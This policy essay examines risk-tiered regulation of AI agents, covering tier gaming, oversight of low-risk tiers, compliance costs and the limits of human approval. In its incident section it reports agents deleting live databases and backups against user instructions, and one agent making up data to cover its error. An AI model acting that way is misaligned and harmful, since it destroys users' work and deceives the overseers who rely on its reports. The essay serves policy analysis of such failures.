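One remedy is to make the steps between tiers smaller. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends graduated bands and phased requirements instead of a single large jump. If five steps of £2,000 replaced one of £10,000, dropping one band would save a provider only £2,000, so it would not spend £3,000 on relabelling its agent to do so. Basel II did something similar for short lending commitments. A £100 million commitment of up to a year had needed no capital but now generally needed £1.6 million, while a longer one still needed £4 million.

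Bands suit quantities, such as how much money an agent can spend, better than claims that are either true or false. If a provider could move down all five bands by falsely stating that a person approves every action, it would still save £10,000.

For claims like that, regulators need to test what happens in practice. The SCHUFA ruling lends some support to this, since the court considered how strongly banks rely on the score. But the approval rate alone can mislead, because a clerk who approves 99% of payments may be careless or may be checking an agent that is right 99% of the time. A better test of whether the clerk is a real safeguard would be to add 50 wrong payments to the queue, blocked from going out, and see whether the clerk catches 45 of them or only three.

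New York's agency has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. These should work better than reading published audits, though recruiters may be more careful when an inspector is watching. They also take staff time, so a regulator would have to focus on a sample.

A third remedy is a menu of regulatory tracks, designed so that a provider's choice reveals its risk. On the audit track, a provider opens its agent to a certified auditor in return for lighter duties, but pays a heavy penalty if the auditor finds a danger it concealed. On the liability track, it can keep its secrets but pays for all the harm the agent does. Suppose an audit costs £5,000 and catches 60% of dangerous agents, and the penalty is £300,000. A safe agent causes £8,000 of expected harm a year, and a dangerous one £100,000.

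| | Expected cost on the audit track | Expected cost on the liability track |
|---|---|---|
| Safe agent | £5,000 | £8,000 |
| Dangerous agent | £185,000 | £100,000 |

The provider of the safe agent chooses the audit and the provider of the dangerous one chooses liability, so the regulator learns from their choices which agent is dangerous without having to classify either.

This is clever, but it needs good auditors. If they caught only one dangerous agent in 17, the rate at which New York's agency caught problems, the dangerous agent's expected cost on the audit track would fall to about £23,000, and its provider would pretend the agent was safe. A start-up may not know how dangerous its agent is, so its choice would reveal little. Unless the law also required insurance, a company with few assets might choose the liability track because it could never pay for a disaster.

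## What happens to risks left in the lowest tier?

Most agents will probably end up in the lowest tier, even if every company classifies them honestly. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, 8,650 had light duties, and nearly all of those were harmless. But regulators pay little attention to the lowest tier, so they may not notice when a harmless agent becomes dangerous or when many small harms add up to a large one.

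Environmental regulators had this problem long before AI agents. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) examines how the four environmental regulators of the UK and Ireland deal with sites they consider low risk, such as dry cleaners and septic tanks. Black and Baldwin did the research for those regulators and surveyed just over 100 field officers.

### Low risk or low priority?

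Black and Baldwin conclude that in practice "low risk" means "low priority". They found that measuring a risk and deciding how much attention it deserves affect each other, although in theory the measurement comes first. A regulator may label only as many sites "high risk" as it has the staff to deal with, so a site can be "low risk" mainly because others are worse. But the four regulators also charged high-risk sites higher fees, which gave them a reason to keep sites in that category. Regulators also disagreed about whether even coal-fired power stations could count as low risk.

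Because the regulator's staff and budget stay the same, paying more attention to high risks means paying less to low ones. Suppose a regulator can carry out 1,500 inspections a year across the 10,000 agents. Inspecting each of the 1,350 agents under strict duties every 18 months takes 900 inspections a year. The remaining 600 are enough to inspect each agent in the light tier about once every 14 years. If the regulator inspected the strict tier every year instead, it could inspect each light-tier agent only about once every 58 years.

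Gaps this long are plausible. Black and Baldwin cite a 2007 parliamentary report, according to which the average British firm could expect a visit from the Health and Safety Executive once every 14.5 years.

How a regulator groups risks also matters. Cleaning one milking parlour puts only a little effluent into a river, so a regulator who judges each farm separately will rate them all as low risk. But thousands of farms doing the same thing can pollute the river badly, and to see this the regulator has to assess the practice instead of the farm.

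The EU's AI Act mostly assigns a system to a tier according to its use, so a drafting assistant is in the same tier whether it has ten users or ten million.

### Four types of low risk

Black and Baldwin divide low risks into four types, based on whether the risk would be low even without safeguards and whether it could change or accumulate before the regulator next reviews it. Each of the two low-stakes example agents can fall into any of the four types, depending on how people use it.

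| Type of low risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Inherently low and stable | The drafting assistant in one small office, with no plans to give it new tools |
| Low because of safeguards, and stable | The file sorter, if the company's system restricts it to copies |
| Inherently low, but may change or accumulate | The drafting assistant with a million users |
| Low because of safeguards, and may change or accumulate | The file sorter, if its users can give it the original files |

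Letting the file sorter work only on copies is a safeguard. The drafting assistant doesn't need this protection, at least while it handles only routine email.

Most of the officers in the survey said their low-risk sites were low risk only because of good controls. Those controls can weaken when managers change or become complacent. If the same is true of agents, many agents in the lowest tier are low risk only because of approval steps and access limits that a user can switch off in seconds.

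A light legal tier can also include agents whose risk isn't low. The payment agent is in one of the EU's light tiers, but without a spending cap it would fit none of these four types.

### A million small errors

Suppose there are a million agents in the light tier, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of making an error that costs £500. The expected loss is half a penny per agent per day, which no regulator would bother with if it looked at one agent alone. Together, though, the agents make an average of ten errors a day, which cost £5,000 a day or about £1.8 million a year. If the agents fail independently, the daily total is also fairly predictable, and would exceed £10,000 only about once every two years.

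If all the agents run on the same model, a flaw in it could cause them all to make the error on the same day. The harm would then be £500 million, as much as independent errors would cause in 274 years.

A regulator who only multiplies probability by harm could miss the difference between scattered failures and a shared flaw. If ten out of a million agents fail each day and each failure loses a customer £500, the expected harm is £5,000 a day, or half a penny per agent. The expected harm is the same if a shared flaw has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of making all million agents fail at once. But a provider can compensate ten customers a day and help them recover their data. It probably couldn't do this for a million customers at once, and businesses that rely on each other would all be in trouble on the same day.

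A real flaw would probably affect far fewer agents. If it occurred only with unusual settings that one user in 100 had, it would cause £5 million of harm, which is still nearly three years' worth of independent errors. Providers can similarly limit the damage by releasing each update to 1% of users first, as long as they notice the flaw before everyone else gets the update.

### Medical devices on the lighter route

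Medical devices provide some of the best evidence about what happens in a lightly regulated tier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts them into three classes. Low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, are usually exempt from review. Moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs, typically go through a process called 510(k), in which the maker only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. High-risk devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial.

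*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), a study led by Diana Zuckerman, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the device could have caused serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through the lighter route, 21 (19%) had premarket approval and eight (7%) had been exempt from review. Zuckerman (2011) told a US Senate committee that two other studies, one of them paid for by the largest trade group for device makers, also found that most of the highest-risk recalls involved the lighter route, though they drew different conclusions.

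The 71% figure means little unless we know how many devices take the lighter route. An FDA spokeswoman told Claims Journal (2011) that the result was "not surprising" because most products take that route, and that most of the 19,000 devices cleared through it had caused no problems.

A later study, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), followed 28,556 devices that came to market between 2008 and 2017, whether or not they were recalled.

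| | Lighter route | Stricter route |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Share of all devices | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Devices with a high-risk recall | 216 | 16 |
| Share of the route's devices with a high-risk recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Share of all devices with a high-risk recall | 93% | 7% |

Dubin and colleagues found that, after allowing for time on the market, the hazard of a high-risk recall was 7.3 times as high for devices from the stricter route as for those from the lighter one. The FDA therefore seems to have sorted the devices reasonably well. But the lighter route had 91 times as many devices, so most high-risk recalls still involved its devices.

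The comparison is imperfect because makers and regulators follow the stricter route's devices more closely after approval, so they may find a larger share of their faults. Dubin and colleagues also left out exempt devices and, following the FDA's practice, counted later modifications of an approved device as part of the original.

Better sorting would probably have prevented only a few of the earlier recalls. According to the National Center for Health Research's *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls*, Zuckerman's team thought 12% of the 80 recalled devices from the lighter route, or about ten, should have had the stricter review because they had risky or life-sustaining purposes. The other 70 or so were apparently on the right route and still failed in a way that could have seriously hurt someone.

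If AI agents follow the same pattern as medical devices, a regulator could put nearly every agent in the right tier and still find that most of the serious incidents come from the lowest one. The recall figures can't show whether strict duties would have prevented the recalls, since devices tested in clinical trials also fail.

### Agents that caused harm from a light tier

There are no comparable figures for agents, but there are many individual cases involving widely used products. The first two below come from the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) and *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The others come from the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users*, which describes many of its cases as having "reportedly" happened.

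- In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it not to alter any code, then made up data to cover the error.
- In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted all the data and backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours and disrupted PocketOS's customers too.
- In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the files in one user's home directory and, three days later, another user's live database.
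- A gym member's agent removed another member from a waiting list.
- Meta's Muse agent shared a seller's home address and arranged a pickup the seller wasn't expecting.
- In November 2026, researchers found that Claude Code had saved passwords and other credentials in settings files, which developers then published. They found 31,088 of these secrets, and 5,343 still worked.

All these agents would probably have been in the EU AI Act's transparency or minimal tier, because the Act does not list writing code, booking gym classes or selling second-hand goods as high-risk uses. The companies that trained the underlying models may have had separate duties.

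A law based on autonomy would probably have put the agents that deleted data in a stricter tier. It might not have covered the password leak, because the published passwords were in commands that users had approved and saved for reuse. The approval step contributed to that leak.

Even strict duties might not have prevented the GPT-5.6 deletions. According to *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026), OpenAI's own safety report, published before the model's release, described a similar accident inside the company. A user had asked the agent to delete three virtual machines, and when it couldn't find them, it deleted three others. OpenAI knew about the problem and released the model anyway, so a duty to test would have added little by itself. A rule that agents need approval before they delete anything permanently, as Singapore's framework suggests, would have been more likely to help.

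*OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* (Jucan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the file deletions but called them rare and a good-faith mistake. 鹭羽 adds that they usually required several conditions at once, including that the user had given the agent full access. The deletions are a small version of the shared flaw, because each user had chosen the settings for one agent, but the tendency to delete too much came from a model they all used.

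In another entry in the AI Incident Database, a coding agent wiped the live database of a developer's personal project. The AI Act places no deployer's duties on private users, so even if the agent had been in the high-risk tier, only duties on its provider could have helped.

#### What the incident counts leave out

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Channel Dive reports that StackGen, which sells a platform for running IT systems, found at least nine documented cases of agents destroying data or live systems over about two years. These counts don't show how often agents go wrong, because the number of agents in use and the number of unreported accidents are both unknown.

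Some reports are also disputed. In October 2026, a Swedish reality show lost an entire season weeks before its premiere, and people blamed an AI agent (Euronews, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season*, 2026). The broadcaster, TV4, denied that an agent had deleted the footage (Priestley, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, 2026).

Agents are also not the main source of reported harm from AI. In early 2026, the largest category of incidents was scams and fraud using synthetic media, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). The cases above are good evidence that agents in light tiers can cause serious losses, but weak evidence that such losses are common enough to justify stricter duties.

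### Watching the lowest tier cheaply

Black and Baldwin list 22 tools for regulating low risks. The lightest is to exempt a site without requiring it to register, which is close to how the EU treats agents in the minimal tier. They think exemption suits risks that don't change, but it leaves the regulator with no list of whom to inspect or warn. A minimum set of duties for all agents would help, especially if it included registration.

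Their most detailed example is septic tanks. Ireland alone has more than 300,000, most of them belonging to households that rarely think about them. The regulators at a workshop classed them as a risk that was low because of safeguards but could change or accumulate. Routine inspections would have cost too much, so they considered cheaper methods:

- sampling nearby water and inspecting tanks only where it is polluted
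- inspecting a few tanks at random
- asking owners to check and certify their own tanks
- working with the industry on better design and installation.

Most of these have equivalents for agents. Instead of sampling water, a regulator could track how often customers ask cloud companies to restore deleted data, and investigate any jump after a new model comes out. Working with the industry on design may be even more useful for agents than for septic tanks, because a model's developer can change the software for all its users at once. After the July deletions, OpenAI said it was adding safeguards.

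Random checks can also find shared flaws by inspecting only a small share of agents. If a flaw affects 1% of the million agents, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten affected agents, and the chance of it including none is less than 1 in 20,000. The same sample size would work equally well for ten million agents. But the sample would have a 37% chance of missing a flaw that affected only one agent in 1,000, and an inspector would still have to recognise the flaw in an agent that had not yet gone wrong.

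Another option is to leave inspections to someone who already visits the site. England's Environment Agency used to visit certain pig and poultry farms twice a year. Under a scheme that began in 2010, companies that already checked farms for supermarkets inspected them every year and sent the agency the results, and the agency visited only once every three years. An insurer that audits its customers' AI agents could do the same for a regulator, though someone would need to check the insurer's work.

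Waiting for complaints is the cheapest way to learn that a risk has changed, and it is often how the officers in the survey found out. Black and Baldwin point out that complaints work when the water has turned purple but are largely useless for pollution from many small sources. Similarly, the owner of a deleted database will notice at once, but a published password may go unnoticed until someone uses it, and a person who loses a place on a waiting list may never learn that an agent was involved.

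AI can reduce the work of sorting the complaints a regulator receives. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to classify reports because they are becoming too numerous for people to read. This would help a regulator notice when 200 small complaints concern the same model, but it would not reveal harms that nobody reports.

### Does less inspection lead to less compliance?

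Long gaps between inspections may matter less than they appear to. Black and Baldwin cite research from 2009 and 2010 suggesting that inspections can have little effect on compliance. Lengthening the time between them made very little or no difference to how quickly compliance declined. If that is also true of agents, a regulator could move inspectors from the drafting assistant to the payment agent with almost no effect on the drafting assistant's compliance.

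Some evidence also supports the cheaper methods. Several American states asked small businesses to certify their own environmental compliance and used random and targeted inspections as a check. Black and Baldwin report that compliance improved.

These findings weaken the case for inspecting the lowest tier often, but they don't support exempting it from the rules, because the sites still had legal duties and could still be inspected. Agents can also change much faster than most workplaces or farms. A company that complied at its last inspection may have replaced its agent's model several times since, and may now be breaking a rule without anyone having decided to.

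Inspections can be useful even when they don't make firms more compliant. An inspector who reads the logs of 1,000 agents could discover that all the agents have the same flaw.

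## What would strict duties for every agent cost?

If every agent had strict duties, regulators would have no lowest tier to neglect. But much of the effort would go into harmless agents such as the drafting assistant. A uniform duty to take reasonable care mostly avoids this waste. Strict procedures cost money and take up the attention of the people who check agents and the officials who supervise them.

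### The price per system

No provider has yet had to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, so every cost estimate is a forecast. The most detailed is in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote for the European Commission. They estimated the yearly cost of meeting the planned requirements for a typical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop.

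| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 343 hours of paperwork, checks, meetings and training, at €32 an hour | €10,977 |
| A fifth of a full-time employee | €12,800 |
| Security testing | €5,000 |
| Extra data | €500 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of the development cost. The researchers expected firms to do some of this work anyway, which reduced the extra cost to €18,629, or 11%. Certification by an outside body would add between €16,800 and €23,000. The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gave lower figures: €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements, €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, and €5,000 to €8,000 a year in running costs.

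The estimates depend heavily on the hourly rate. Most experts the researchers consulted thought €32 was too low for AI staff, and at €64 the total would be about €53,000. Bauer Group's *Effort Assessment & Go/No-Go*, one company's planning guide, estimates 268 to 536 hours to prepare a high-risk system, which is close to the study's 343. At the guide's rate of €120 an hour, preparation costs €32,000 to €64,000, followed by €12,000 to €25,000 a year.

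Bauer Group's guide also rules out selling any system in the EU that needs an outside assessment. If other companies did the same, strict duties for every agent would take some harmless ones off the market, and none of these estimates includes that loss.

The CEPS study projected that the duties would cost the whole EU €3.5 billion to €7.3 billion in 2025 if they covered every AI system, and about a tenth of that if they covered only high-risk ones. The lower figure rests on an assumption that 10% of systems would be high-risk. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, challenged this share in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, arguing that the law's definition of high-risk was broad.

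In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, strict duties at €18,629 each would cost €161 million for the 8,650 agents in the light tier. That is €1.6 million for each of the 100 dangerous agents that sorting missed.

But a provider pays most of these costs once per system, however many customers it has. If 10,000 offices use the same drafting assistant, €29,277 comes to about €3 per office. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) borrows a rule from computer security that spending on protection should not exceed about 37% of the expected loss. A drafting assistant with an expected loss of £500 a year in one office would justify spending at most £185. The same product in 1,000 offices could justify up to £185,000, provided the duties reduced the risk. The waste is therefore greatest for agents with few users, such as a file sorter that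 a company builds for itself.

### Why small firms pay more

The largest cost for a small firm may be its quality management system, the documented procedures it uses to control and check its work. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) put the cost of a new one at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. A firm that sells 20 agents could spread the set-up cost across them, at no more than €16,500 each, but a firm that sells only one has to recover the full set-up and annual costs from that agent.

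CEPS published these figures to correct a widely reported claim that a small business would pay €400,000 for a single product. It pointed out that a firm pays the full amount only if it doesn't already have a quality system. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems had one, so including the cost would be "misleading". That may be too optimistic for start-ups, since CEPS noted in its study that many software-only companies had to certify a quality system for the first time under the EU's medical device rules.

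Large developers can absorb the cost much more easily. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), which argued for stricter rules, estimated that even the heaviest requirements then under discussion would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a large general-purpose model.

The GDPR, which was already in force, provides some evidence of the same pattern. Darapaneni and colleagues cite research that found that technology firms' profits fell 2.1%, with small firms bearing most of the cost and large ones gaining from the resulting concentration. The EU has tried to soften this for AI with relief for firms that outgrow the official definition of a small business before they can afford a large company's compliance staff. ACT, a trade association that lobbied for the change, welcomes it in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026).

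### What happens when people approve everything

A provider can spread the cost of testing over its customers, but each customer has to supply its own people to approve an agent's actions. If a law required approval for every action, those people might also stop reading the requests.

Coding agents provide the best data on the effects of strict duties, because many of them used to ask for approval before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. A quarter of sessions started with the requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they seem to pay more attention when a request covers a whole task.

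People who switch off approvals may still be supervising the agent. In Anthropic's earlier data, experienced users, who switch off approvals more often, interrupted the agent in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

People could also be right to approve 97% of commands if nearly all of them are safe. To test whether people notice a dangerous one, Anthropic had an outside firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

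An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so adding a person would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Still, the results fit older research by Parasuraman and Manzey on complacency in people who supervise machines. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites this research and argues that people catch fewer errors when they approve every action at high volume than when they check a sample properly.

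Suppose ten of 1,000 payments are wrong. A clerk who glances at all 1,000 and notices 5% of the errors will find an average of 0.5. A clerk who studies a random 200 and notices 90% of the errors in them will find an average of 1.8. The second clerk finds more errors, but can't stop those payments if the money has already left.

As *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out, an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy than its settings suggest.

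One remedy in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* is to limit how many requests each reviewer handles. When requests exceed the limit, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. If every action needed approval, the drafting assistant's requests would compete with the payment agent's for the same reviewers.

Approving only irreversible actions would take far less time than approving every action. In its earlier study, Anthropic classed 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls as irreversible. At 30 seconds each, approving all the calls would take about 8,300 hours, and approving only the irreversible ones would take about 67.

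### Balancing harm against the cost of review

Darapaneni and colleagues offer a formula for how much an agent should do without review. The expected cost per action is:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* is the basic expected harm from an unreviewed action. β measures how much worse the harm gets when errors feed into later unreviewed actions. As the agent gets more autonomy, the first term, the cost of review, falls, while the second term, the harm, rises faster and faster.

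The total cost is lowest when:

a = (c − h) / 2βh

The agent should act without review if this is above 1, and a person should review everything if it is zero or below.

Suppose a review takes two minutes of a clerk's time and costs £1, and β is 1.5, the value Darapaneni and colleagues use. The two middle rows match their examples, and the other rows use the earlier risk figures for the drafting assistant and the payment agent.

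| Agent | Expected harm per unreviewed action | Best share of actions without review |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | 10p | 100% |
| Low-stakes agent | 30p | 78% |
| Medium-stakes agent | 80p | 8% |
| Payment agent | £2 | 0% |

A rule requiring review of every email from the drafting assistant would cost £1 per email and avoid 25p of harm, even after counting the errors that feed into later ones, for a net loss of 75p per email.

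The formula's main weakness is its assumption that a reviewed action does no harm. Leaving aside errors that spread, a clerk who catches 90% of the payment agent's mistakes prevents £1.80 of harm for every £1 spent on review. If the clerk catches only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, that falls to 27p and the review isn't worth its cost. Since people catch less as they get more requests, requiring approval for harmless actions can make them worse at catching dangerous ones.

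Nobody has estimated the formula's parameters either, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge. It can show why the right amount of review differs between agents, but a regulator can't yet use it to set that amount.

*Minimal Oversight* (2026) sets a minimum quality for the agent's work, rather than a price for harm, and looks for the cheapest schedule of reviews that maintains it. If an agent can run for ten days before its work might fall below the minimum, a person has to review it at least every ten days. Unstable models and complicated work need more frequent reviews. This may suit the hiring recommender better, since nobody has to put a price on discrimination, but someone still has to choose the minimum.

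### Can regulators read what they receive?

In its impact assessment, the European Commission expected the new authorities to need between one and 25 full-time staff in each member state, and five at EU level. The CEPS study assumed that an outside assessor would take 20 hours to review the documents for one system. If each assessor works 1,600 hours a year, reviewing the 1,350 agents under strict duties in the earlier example would occupy 17 assessors for a year, and reviewing all 10,000 agents would occupy 125.

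Under the AI Act, providers often assess themselves, and a regulator doesn't have to read every file. But a company that expects nobody to read its file has less reason to do the work properly. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that when penalties are already large, compliance depends mainly on the chance of getting caught.

A longer list of duties can also lower the chance that an audit finds a particular fault. In one example, an auditor checks eight of a company's 20 safeguards and recognises 80% of the faults in those eight, so any given fault has a 32% chance of being found. If the company had 50 safeguards and the auditor still checked eight, the chance would be 13%. The auditor could do better by concentrating on the riskiest safeguards or using software to check more of them.

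### Do light tiers stay light?

Tiers save money and attention only if companies in the light tier actually do less. learninghealthadam, in *Risk-based regulation is vague regulation*, gives three examples from American medical research in which institutions kept doing more than the rules required:

- **Ethics review:** universities often send low-risk studies to their ethics boards even though the rules exempt them. A 2018 change widened the exemption, but the practice continued.
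- **Clinical trial data:** the FDA used to expect companies to check every item of trial data against the original records. Since 2013 it has encouraged them to concentrate on the riskiest data, but few have fully taken this up.
- **Early drug trials:** the FDA doesn't require full manufacturing standards for the first small trials, yet many institutions follow them. A venture capital firm's policy paper even described the standards as compulsory, and said they often added more than $10 million to the cost.

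The essay blames over-compliance on vague rules. If a regulator tells companies to do what is proportionate without saying what that means, the safest choice for a compliance officer is to do everything. This is plausible, but the essay gives no figures on how common over-compliance is. It also concedes that some companies have good reasons to over-comply. For example, a drug maker that plans to sell its product will need to meet the full standards later.

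If half of the 8,650 agents in the light tier went through the strict procedures anyway, tiers would save about €81 million instead of €161 million. If all of those agents were harmless, strict duties for every agent would become better than tiers at about half the earlier break-even point, because they would add less cost and still catch the same 100 dangerous agents.

The AI Act's lowest tier may avoid some of this, because it has no specific duties for companies to misread. Bauer Group's guide budgets no hours for minimal-risk systems and only eight to 16 for those with transparency duties. The problem is more likely when a provider can't tell whether its product is high-risk, as may happen with a general office agent. The essay recommends clearer thresholds and "safe harbors", conditions a company can meet to be sure it is complying. These would reassure cautious companies, though clear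 thresholds are easier to game.

### Would shared tools make strict duties cheap?

Supporters of uniform duties can reply that these burdens will shrink once logging, checking and reporting are built into the tools that everyone uses. The best evidence for this concerns the burden on people's attention. Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than its testers did, and the company doesn't charge most Claude Code users for it.

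Cursor, which makes another coding agent, has a similar check. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that users were interrupted in only about 7% of chats that used it, while some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts chats and the other actions. Both companies were also describing their own products.

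There is less evidence that shared tools reduce the cost of paperwork. Bauer Group expects an AI product's quality system to take 10 to 20 hours instead of 40 to 80 if the product already complies with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. That is one company's forecast, and the saving comes from reusing work done for another law. Experts at a workshop for the CEPS study suggested shared platforms that would let small firms split the cost of a quality system, and others pointed to Singapore, which subsidises testing for small firms. The study did not measure how much either idea would save.

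Automatic logging would remove only a small part of the work. In the CEPS estimate, documents and record-keeping took 37 of the 343 hours, while providing information about the system took 113. Most of the rest went on data and on the system's accuracy and robustness. Shared tools could speed up much of this, but someone would still have to decide whether the hiring recommender's data represented the people applying for the job.
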